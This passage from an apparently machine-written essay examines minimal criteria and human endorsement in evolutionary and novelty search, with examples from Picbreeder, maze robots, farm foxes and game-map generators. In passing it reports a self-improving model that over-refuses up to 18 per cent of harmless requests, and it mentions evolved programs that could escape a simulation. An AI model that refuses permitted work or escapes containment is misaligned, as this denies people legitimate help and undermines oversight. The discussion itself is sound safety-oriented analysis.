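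*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that safety can survive self-improvement. It added a penalty for disturbing the parts of a small language model involved in refusing harmful requests. Without the penalty, the model became more capable and much less safe. With a strong penalty, it improved while still refusing more than 95 per cent of harmful requests, though it also refused up to 18 per cent of harmless ones. The method weighs safety against other goals, whereas a minimal criterion would require a minimum level of safety, and refusals are its only measure of safety. The result shows that the loss of safety in the other experiments was not inevitable, at least for a harm the researchers already knew how to test.

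## Could human endorsement be the criterion?

A person looking at a candidate can object to something that nobody thought to test for. An endorsement criterion uses this by letting a candidate reproduce only if people approve of it. Reviewers judge only whether each candidate is acceptable, not which one is best.

Suppose a designer is breeding chairs and sees 12 on the screen. Seven are acceptable, and one of those is the designer's favourite. If only the favourite breeds, the next screen will show 12 variations on it. If all seven breed, a stool and a rocking chair among them can each start a line of descent, even though the designer would never have ranked either first. The designer's taste then limits what can survive, but doesn't push the search towards one kind of chair.

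Human endorsement works as a minimal criterion only if reviewers judge whether each design is acceptable. Someone who has just seen a beautiful chair may reject an ordinary one they would have accepted an hour earlier, and the test then becomes a ranking in practice.

### Whose approval, and for how long

The definition leaves open who the reviewers are and how many of them must agree. The voting rule determines how strict the criterion is. The table gives the chance that a candidate passes when five randomly chosen people review it independently.

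| Share of people who find the candidate acceptable | One approval is enough | Three approvals needed | All five must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.97% | 94% | 33% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |

On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring, one visitor's approval was enough for a picture to reproduce. Visitors could publish their results for others to breed further. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports over 1,000 users and almost 10,000 evolved images in seven years. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the continuing variety to the lack of a single shared objective. If a picture of an egg mutated into something like a teapot, the user was free to pursue teapots.

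A picture that only one person likes does no harm, but if one approval is enough, a single careless reviewer could let a dangerous program through. Requiring all five reviewers to approve lets any one of them block it, but also excludes two thirds of the candidates that 80 per cent of people would accept. No voting rule determines who should be on the panel, and a search's products usually affect more people than those who run it.

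Approval also has to be renewed or inherited, because offspring differ from the parent that was approved. If approval carries over until somebody objects, many small changes can add up to something that nobody would have approved at the start.

If reviewers find a fault late, they also have to decide what to do with the descendants. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for supervising programs that a language model evolves. An expert can ban a program, which stops the search from choosing it as a parent again. The ban applies only to that program, so any children it already has would presumably need their own bans. If each program had two children, the tenth generation alone would contain 1,024 descendants. Banning the whole family would be safer, but it would also remove descendants that had lost the fault.

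Sheth and colleagues warn that people's preferences may adapt to what an open-ended system produces, when the system was supposed to adapt to them. A designer could check for this by occasionally asking reviewers to judge some early candidates again.

### Human choices between bursts of novelty search

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tested how well human selection works together with novelty search. They used the two deceptive mazes from Lehman and Stanley's original experiments. A user saw 12 robots at a time, each drawn as a trail through the maze, and selected the ones to breed from. The user then chose one of three operations:

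- Step made one new generation from the selected robots by recombination and mutation.
- Novelty ran novelty search in the background, starting from 250 variations on the selected robots, and returned with a new set that behaved unlike anything found before.
- Optimize ran an ordinary search for closeness to the exit.

Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms each solved every maze five times. Woolley and Stanley compared these 30 runs per maze with 30 runs of each alternative. In one alternative, people had Step and Optimize but not Novelty. In another, an automatic search earned points for passing markers along the correct route. This tested whether people did well only because they could see the way out.

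| Method | Average evaluations, medium maze | Average evaluations, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human selection with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Human selection without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Fitness with markers on the route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Fitness alone | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

With novelty search available, people needed about 30 choices per run on the medium maze and 32 on the hard one, compared with 149 and 1,180 without it. Runs that combined human choices with novelty search took about five minutes on the medium maze and seven on the hard one, including the time people spent deciding. Individual runs varied widely, but the combination's advantage over every alternative was statistically significant.

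The selection step resembled a pass/fail test, since only the robots a user selected could become parents and the user gave no scores. But users were trying to solve a maze, so they looked for promising robots rather than every acceptable one. The robots' final positions show both influences. Few robots stopped in the large dead ends, as one would expect if users were simply rejecting hopeless behaviour, but many stopped close together at important corners, where users were evidently trying to breed a robot that could make the turn. The Optimize button also added an explicit fitness function.

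People also never saw most of the robots. They saw 32 screens of 12, or 384 robots, which is about 5 per cent of those evaluated on the hard maze. People approved the starting points for each burst of automatic search, but the robots bred within the burst reproduced without approval. Approving only the starting points is efficient, but it would be a weak safeguard if one of the robots bred automatically could do damage.

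The experiment measured speed but not safety. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that similar studies could test whether such hybrids also make the products of a search safer.

### Forty years of choosing tame foxes

The Russian farm-fox experiment is the best-known case of people using behaviour to decide, over many generations, which animals may breed. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the research, describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months the researchers graded the foxes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined for company.

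Only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females were used for breeding in the years before Trut wrote. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* gives almost the same proportions.

In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that sought people out and licked them like dogs. Two per cent of that generation qualified, according to *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a Scientific American article that Trut co-wrote. Trut reports that the share rose to 18 per cent by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes.

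The fox experiment selected strictly towards a goal, which a loose criterion does not do. When 4 per cent of males breed, a trait can be up to 25 times as common among the fathers as among all the males of their generation. A loose criterion might have let every fox breed unless it bit or fled, so a fox that merely tolerated people would have been as eligible to breed as one that adored them. The experiment shows that people can transform a population by judging behaviour, but it doesn't show what a looser criterion would have achieved.

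The task was also easier because Belyaev's team was strengthening a tendency the foxes already had. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, trace the foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them since the nineteenth century and they were already unusually friendly.

The claimed side effects are more doubtful than the tameness. Trut reported that selecting only for tameness also produced white patches, floppy ears and curled tails, as in dogs. If it did, a population could change in ways its breeders had never approved. White patches appeared in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. But ears that were slow to stand up were rare in both groups, at 0.23 per cent and 0.17 per cent. Lord and colleagues point out that the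 Canadian farmers had deliberately bred for white markings and had seen floppy ears. They add that chance could produce large differences between such small breeding populations, and that researchers who expected these traits might have favoured them without noticing.

The dispute continues. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to the critics, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria for a domestication trait are too restrictive. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes a different cause. The foxes are therefore poor evidence that approving one trait brings others with it, although this could happen in another population.

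### How long the reviewing would take

At 10 seconds per candidate, one person would need about 1,390 hours to review the 500,000 candidates of a long maze run, or 35 weeks of full-time work. Reviewing 1 per cent would take about 14 hours. A panel of five would need five times as many person-hours.

Ten seconds is more than enough time to judge some candidates but far too little for others. Woolley and Stanley's users took 10 to 13 seconds per choice, including computing time, and each choice covered 12 robots. They could spend only about a second on each robot because a trail through a maze is easy to take in.

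Programs take longer to evaluate. In a demonstration of EvoMaestro, an expert spent about 16 hours over seven days supervising a run that produced just over 200 programs, an average of nearly five minutes per program. That time included steering the search, and the expert didn't study every program closely. Even so, at that rate 500,000 programs would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 working years.

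People also get tired. Woolley and Stanley cite an estimate that a typical session of interactive evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, addressed this by paying online workers for their judgements, and Picbreeder spread the work over volunteers who enjoyed it. Both methods divide the work among more people without reducing the total, and few people would enjoy reviewing safety reports enough to volunteer.

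A designer can reduce the hours by asking people to review only the candidates that pass an automatic test, since the others can't reproduce anyway. If automatic tests rejected 95 per cent of the 500,000, people could review the rest in about 69 hours, and every parent would still have a person's approval.

### Approving the products or approving the rule

When even that is too much work, people can review a sample, approve a rule that a computer applies, or write principles for an AI model to apply. All three involve human approval, but they guarantee different things.

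| What people do | Human time for 500,000 candidates | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Review every candidate | About 1,390 hours | Somebody found each parent acceptable, given what they could see |
| Review a random 1 per cent | About 14 hours | An estimate of how many candidates are unacceptable |
| Approve a rule | The time to write, test and agree on it | Each parent meets the rule as programmed |
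| Write principles for a model | The time to write them and check some verdicts | The model judged that each parent complied |

Sampling reveals little about any particular candidate. If reviewers sampled 5,000 candidates and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.06 per cent of all candidates were unacceptable. There could still be about 300 unacceptable candidates, any of which may already have offspring. If there were only 50, the reviewers would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time. Sampling can show that a search needs to stop, but it can't serve as the criterion for each individual.

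Approving a rule takes much less work, and thousands of people could vote on one. One person already approves a rule whenever a designer writes a minimal criterion, such as finishing inside the maze. But approving a rule doesn't mean approving everything that satisfies it, as the sorting program that returned an empty list showed. Before a vote, the designer could run the search for a while and show people the strangest candidates that satisfied the rule. They would then know more about what they were agreeing to, though later candidates could still surprise them.

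A model can check every candidate against principles too vague to program, such as "do not deceive the user". But the guarantee is only as good as the model's judgement, and a blind spot in one model affects all 500,000 verdicts, whereas different people make some different mistakes.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what can go wrong when models replace people. The researchers rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models, which can interpret both images and text, choose the pictures. On a measure of visual variety, the human collection scored 0.681, the models' collection 0.614, and a randomly chosen one 0.612. The models kept returning to the same pictures, even when the researchers replaced some of their choices with random ones.

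Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures were then unreadable patterns. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. They suspect that some of the patterns suited many personalities at once.

The models in this experiment chose the pictures they preferred. Asking them only whether a picture is acceptable, yes or no, might reduce variety less, because a favourite would gain nothing over any other acceptable picture. Unreadable patterns could still pass if the model mistook them for something acceptable, so people would still need to check a sample of the verdicts, especially the approvals.

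### Endorsing what nobody understands

Reviewers can sometimes judge a candidate without knowing how it works. The fox breeders judged behaviour without knowing which genes were involved, and Woolley and Stanley's users judged trails without looking at the neural networks behind them. Judging behaviour alone is enough when everything that matters is visible in it, but not when a program could behave differently after the review.

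Even experts find programs hard to judge. When Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and researchers a run of only 50 evolved programs, one said "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Another expert, who advised on the design, had been pasting code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea behind it was. Someone who judges programs this way is endorsing a model's description of them.

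Better tools help people understand the evolution. In a comparison with 12 participants, EvoMaestro averaged 6.20 out of 7 for making the evolution understandable, against 4.65 for an existing interface, and it reduced mental effort. These are the participants' own ratings, though, and people can feel that they understand a program even when they have missed a flaw in it.

An honest reviewer will sometimes have to answer "cannot judge", and a pass/fail test must count that answer as a pass or a fail. One reason to count it as a fail is that a person who can't tell whether something is acceptable has not endorsed it. The more practical reason is that passing such candidates would select for incomprehensibility, which can spread in the same way as heritable false passes. If all of the incomprehensible candidates pass but only half of the understandable ones do, an incomprehensible type that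 starts as one in 1,000 is in the majority after ten generations.

If a verdict of "cannot judge" counts as a fail, selection favours candidates that people can understand. It may also favour candidates that only seem easy to understand, which is another kind of false pass.

A search that requires human endorsement can't go far beyond what its reviewers understand. It discards strange stepping stones whether they are harmless or dangerous, much as MCC discards a maze that is slightly too hard. The loss is likely to grow as the search's products become harder to predict.

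A designer can recover some of this by storing the candidates that nobody could judge, without letting them reproduce. Reviewers could return to them later, when they had seen more of the search or had better tools. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much complexity or novelty each new product may add, which would give reviewers time to keep up but slow the search. Human selection may also help by finding simpler solutions. On the hard maze, the networks that Woolley and Stanley's users evolved averaged 0.5 hidden neurons, compared with 3.3 under novelty search alone.

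How much the search should give up for human endorsement depends on what an unexamined candidate could do. It is safe to let a picture reproduce before anyone understands it, but a program with access to someone's email should not reproduce until somebody can explain it.

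## How much diversity does a criterion cost?

A minimal criterion reduces diversity in two ways. It removes every design that fails, as intended. It can also make viable designs unreachable when every path to them runs through designs that fail and so have no offspring. A designer can easily overlook this second loss because the search never finds the missing designs.

### Viable designs out of reach

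In the map below, each cell is a design, and a mutation moves the search one cell up, down, left or right. S is the seed, ○ marks a viable design and × marks one that fails.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ○ | ○ | × | ○ | ○ |
| B | ○ | S | × | ○ | ○ |
| C | ○ | ○ | × | ○ | ○ |
| D | ○ | ○ | × | ○ | ○ |
| E | ○ | ○ | × | ○ | ○ |

The criterion removes only five of the 25 designs, all in column 3. But because those designs can't have offspring, the search also can't reach the ten viable designs in columns 4 and 5. If C3 passed and E5 failed instead, the criterion would still remove five designs, but the search could reach all the others. The pass rate alone therefore doesn't show how much diversity a criterion removes.

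The designs a search can reach are the seed, every viable design one mutation away from it, every viable design one mutation away from those, and so on. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses a similar definition for algorithms that look for the best setting of a system while trying only settings they can infer to be safe. *BOATS* (2024) shows how one such algorithm can miss the best setting. The safe settings ran from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best was 14. Starting in the lower range, the algorithm found the best setting there but never reached 14. It could have reached 14 if some of its starting points had been nearby.

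*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) concludes that the best one can hope for is to explore the safe region connected to the starting point. The guarantee in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also covers only the reachable part.

An evolutionary search has a little more freedom because it creates a candidate before testing it. A mutation that moved two cells at once could jump from column 2 to column 4.

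### When viable designs stay connected

A two-dimensional map may make isolation look more likely than it is. Real designs can vary in hundreds of ways, and each extra trait offers another way around an obstacle. Gavrilets and Gravner (1997), in *Percolation on the Fitness Hypercube and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation*, studied this for organisms that are either viable or not. They pictured the possible types as a flat surface with many holes, now known as a "holey" fitness landscape. Percolation theory, which studies when random connections join into a large network, predicts when a population can cross it.

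Suppose each type has L traits, and each trait has two possible states. There are 2ᴸ types, and each has L neighbours that differ from it in one trait. If types are viable at random with probability p, a viable type has pL viable neighbours on average. When that number is above 1, paths from a type tend to branch and merge into one large region. When it is below 1, they soon die out. A large connected region therefore exists, roughly, when:

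p > 1/L

Gravner, Pitman and Gavrilets, in *Percolation on fitness landscapes*, restate this result and give an equation for δ, the chance that the paths from a viable type die out. With e ≈ 2.718, it is:

δ = e^(−pL × (1 − δ))

This is also roughly the share of viable types outside the large region. The mathematics is exact only as L grows without limit, but it gives a good idea of what happens when L is 100 and the threshold is 1 per cent. Suppose 5 per cent of types pass a test of function, and the designer adds an independent safety test:

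| Share that pass the safety test | Share that pass both | Average viable neighbours | Viable types outside the large region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no safety test) | 5% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 11% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 1.25 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 | No large region exists |

The 50 per cent safety test halves the number of viable types but leaves most of the remaining types connected. The 10 per cent test still leaves about 6 × 10²⁷ viable types, but 61 per cent of them have no viable neighbour. From a randomly chosen seed, the search could reach only one other type on average. The large connected region disappears when the safety test passes fewer than 20 per cent of types, so making the test slightly stricter near that point can greatly reduce diversity.

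Larger mutations lower the threshold. If a mutation can change one or two of the 100 traits, each type has 5,050 neighbours instead of 100. By the same reasoning, the threshold falls to about 0.02 per cent, and the types that pass the 10 per cent safety test are connected again.

### Why real criteria aren't random

The calculation assumes that a type's chance of passing doesn't depend on whether its neighbours pass, and that safety doesn't depend on function. Neither is likely to hold. Consider a robot that must reach a shelf quickly enough to be useful without moving so forcefully that it could hurt someone:

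| Design | Does the job | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast with a short arm | Yes | Yes |
| Slow with a long arm | Yes | Yes |
| Fast with a long arm | Yes | No |
| Slow with a short arm | No | Yes |

If the robot only has to do the job, the search can get from the first design to the second through the fast robot with a long arm. If it only has to be safe, the search can go through the slow robot with a short arm. If the criterion requires both, the two designs still pass, but each intermediate robot fails one of the tests, so the search can't use either path. Adding a safety test can therefore separate designs that were connected under either test alone.

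Proteins show a similar effect. *An experimental assay of the interactions of amino acids from orthologous sequences* found that some working versions of a protein had no viable path between them. The simplest explanation was a threshold effect, in which changes that were each harmless in some versions could together stop the protein from working.

Similar designs also tend to pass or fail together. Gravner and colleagues model this by randomly linking neighbouring types, which must then share a result. With 100 traits and an average of 0.6 links per type, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.4 per cent, so a criterion that 0.5 per cent of types pass would leave a large connected region. But with two links per type, the threshold rises to about 2.9 per cent. Most types then belong to a single block that passes or fails as a whole, and will probably fail. These figures come from an approximate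 argument that Gravner and colleagues checked by simulation but did not prove.

Their results are more encouraging for criteria that forbid particular combinations, such as a program having access to both medical records and email. According to their formulas, if 50 randomly chosen pairs of trait states are forbidden among 100 traits, fewer than one type in 1,000 passes, but there is about a 91 per cent chance that all the viable types form a single connected region. About 37 of the traits appear in no rule, so the search can vary them freely. At around 100 forbidden pairs, it becomes likely that no type passes. Rules that forbid combinations of three states may be worse, because calculations from physics suggest that the viable types break up into very many separate regions shortly before they disappear.

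Real landscapes may also contain narrow passages that a search takes a long time to find. Yubero, Manrubia and Aguirre (2017), in *The space of genotypes is a network of networks*, simulated landscapes in which similar types had similar fitness but many types were not viable. When enough types were not viable, populations got stuck in one local network for a while and then suddenly jumped to another through a narrow link.

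### What the criterion cost in simulated houses

In the house-furnishing experiment by Charity and colleagues, plain novelty search found 181 novel houses and MCNS about 62, but most of the 181 were probably uninhabitable. The average score limits how many could have passed. It was 0.033 in plain novelty search's final population, compared with 0.139 under a pass mark of 0.1 and 0.162 under one of 0.2. Since scores can't be negative, at most 33 per cent of a population that averages 0.033 can score 0.1 or more. If the 181 houses were like the final population, at most about 60 would have passed at 0.1 and about 30 at 0.2. The criterion may therefore not have reduced the number of viable houses found, and at the higher pass mark it may have roughly doubled it. This estimate is rough, because the 181 houses came from the whole run, but it is a better comparison than 181 against 62.

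Maximising the score reduced variety much more. A simple algorithm that always kept the better of a house and its mutated copy reached an average best score of 0.63, compared with about 0.57 for the versions of novelty search. But it produced only one house per run, and 70 per cent of those houses contained table football or table tennis, the objects that best met the occupant's needs for fun and company.

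### Keeping failures as stepping stones

If failed designs are stepping stones to viable ones, a search can keep them in a separate population. *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues, 2008) describes such a method, where "feasible" means viable. The algorithm selects viable designs for a high score and failing designs only for violating the constraints less. It tests every child and puts it in the viable or failing population based on the result, regardless of which population its parents came from.

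Kimbrough and colleagues followed one typical run on a standard problem with seven variables and a known solution. The algorithm came very close to that solution. Even in the last 100 of the run's 5,000 generations, failing parents produced an average of 3.3 viable children per generation, and viable parents produced an average of 4.8 failing ones. In some cases, most of the best solution's genetic material came from the failing population.

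Liapis and colleagues adapted the method to novelty search for their strategy-game maps, where a viable map needs open paths between all the bases and from the bases to the resources. Both versions of their constrained novelty search breed viable maps for novelty. They differ in how they treat the failures:

- Feasible–infeasible novelty search (FINS) favours failing maps with fewer blocked paths.
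- Feasible–infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) favours failing maps that differ from other failing maps.

To measure how far a map is from passing, FINS uses:

distance = u_b / (B × (B − 1)) + u_r / (R × B)

Here B is the number of bases, R is the number of resources, u_b is the number of blocked paths between bases, and u_r is the number of blocked paths between bases and resources. A map with two connected bases and four resources has eight possible paths between bases and resources. If three are blocked, its distance is 3/8, or 0.375.

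Both versions also reserve at least half of all offspring for viable parents. Otherwise the viable population can become very small. On large maps with recombination, FI2NS ended with an average of 44 viable maps with this rule and about one without it.

The runs that began with one viable map are the best test of whether failures help a search spread, because they didn't depend on finding a viable map first. The table shows the average percentage of tiles that differed between two viable maps after 100 generations.

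| Map size | How offspring vary | MCNS | FINS | FI2NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Recombination | 34.3% | 41.7% | 48.1% |
| Large | Recombination | 27.4% | 36.0% | 43.1% |
| Medium | Mutation only | 55.5% | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| Large | Mutation only | 49.0% | 47.2% | 46.7% |

With recombination, keeping the failures made the viable maps considerably more varied, although there were only about half as many as under MCNS. With mutation alone, the gain in variety almost disappeared, probably because each mutation changed between 5 and 20 per cent of a map's tiles, a change often large enough to cross a band of failing maps. Recombination mostly rearranged pieces of existing maps, so it benefited more from a separate store of failed maps.

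Across the experiments, each two-population method produced significantly more diversity than MCNS in 28 of 42 comparisons. Most of the exceptions had populations of 20 or 50, which were too small to divide in two. The results support keeping individuals that fail the criterion in some searches, but they don't show that these methods reached regions MCNS couldn't, because the failing population may only have preserved useful variation.

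Other game designers have used the same idea. In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues combined it with MAP-Elites to create levels in which players dodge many projectiles. *Generating Angry Birds Like Levels with Domino Effects* (2020) reports levels that were more varied than an earlier generator's and still playable.

### Breeding unsafe candidates

With a safety criterion, the failing population consists of unsafe candidates, which the search breeds by design. FINS would favour the candidates closest to passing, which are also the ones a noisy test is most likely to pass by mistake. FI2NS would favour candidates that are unsafe in new ways.

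As a result, more false passes would reach the viable population. Suppose safe and unsafe parents each produce 50 offspring per generation, and 5 per cent of the safe parents' offspring are unsafe, compared with 80 per cent of the unsafe parents' offspring. If the test misses 1 per cent of unsafe candidates, then over 1,000 generations it will wrongly pass about 25 offspring of safe parents and 400 offspring of unsafe ones. These numbers are invented, but a difference in this direction is likely because offspring tend to resemble their parents.

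This may be acceptable in a simulation if a design can cause harm only when somebody uses it in the real world, as with an unsafe walking style for a robot. A collection of unsafe designs could even help the designer improve the test, but any design would still need a more realistic test before anyone used it there.

A simulation offers less protection when the design itself is dangerous. A program that breaks into computers or the recipe for a toxic molecule could do harm if somebody copied it from the archive, even if the search had tested it only in isolation. Simulation is also not enough if the candidate is a program that could escape from it. In such cases, the designer should probably accept that the search will miss some safe designs.

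A less risky approach would be to relax only the part of the criterion whose failures are harmless, so that useless designs could breed but unsafe ones could not. In the robot example, the slow robot with a short arm would then connect the two acceptable designs. In the example with 100 random traits, if 10 per cent of types are safe, a safe type has ten safe neighbours on average, so nearly all safe types are connected. These include nearly all the safe types that also work, which were isolated when the search required both properties at every step.

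The search would be slower, which reflects Sheth and colleagues' trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. Only one in 20 of the safe types in this example would work, so the search could spend most of its effort on useless designs. It would also still miss any safe region that can be reached from the seed only through unsafe designs.

Starting from several safe seeds can help with those regions if the designer already knows a safe design in each. *GoSafe* (2021) offers another option for physical robots. It can try a controller unlike any it has tried before, but only from a starting position where a known backup controller can intervene in time to keep the robot safe. This can reveal safe controllers that small steps from the original would not reach, without breeding any unsafe controllers.

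### Measuring whether divergence survives

An experiment on how much a criterion reduces diversity should count only viable designs. To compare plain novelty search with MCNS, for example, a researcher could give both the same number of evaluations and then apply the criterion to everything plain novelty search found. Otherwise, useless or unsafe designs would count as diversity.

*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) uses a measure that would suit this purpose. It divides the possible behaviours into bins and adds up the quality of the best individual found in each. If quality is pass or fail, the total is the number of bins with at least one viable individual. This count is more informative than the average difference between individuals. If a population of 100 maps contained 50 copies each of two maps with no tiles in common, the average difference would be 50.5 per cent,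 higher than any of the recombination results in the table above, even though there were only two designs.

The bins should also measure something other than what the search rewards. Pugh and colleagues rewarded some robots for stopping in new places in a maze, but measured diversity by the direction each robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run. Four directions give 1,024 possible combinations. Liapis and colleagues used differences between tiles both to select maps and to measure diversity, and they warn that using the same measure for both may have made mutation look better than it was.

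A researcher could measure reachability directly in a problem small enough to test every type. Twenty traits with two states each give 1,048,576 types, so a computer could find all the connected regions and check how many of them the search enters. In a larger problem, the researcher could start searches from different seeds and see whether each finds the others' designs. If they don't, the researcher could run a simulated control in which designs that fail the criterion can still reproduce. If the control quickly finds the missing designs, the criterion probably kept the original searches from reaching them.

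The rate at which a search fills new viable bins matters more than the final total, because a search that found everything early may have stopped diverging. But a period without new bins doesn't prove that it has stopped, because populations like those Yubero and colleagues simulated can stay stuck for a long time before escaping. The bins must also describe behaviour that matters. In Chromaria, the version with no criterion filled every colour bin even though its creatures had lost the ability to plant themselves.

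Finally, the researcher should retest a sample from every bin with a method not used during the search. If a search fills 200 bins but 60 of them contain only false passes, it has found 140 kinds of viable design.
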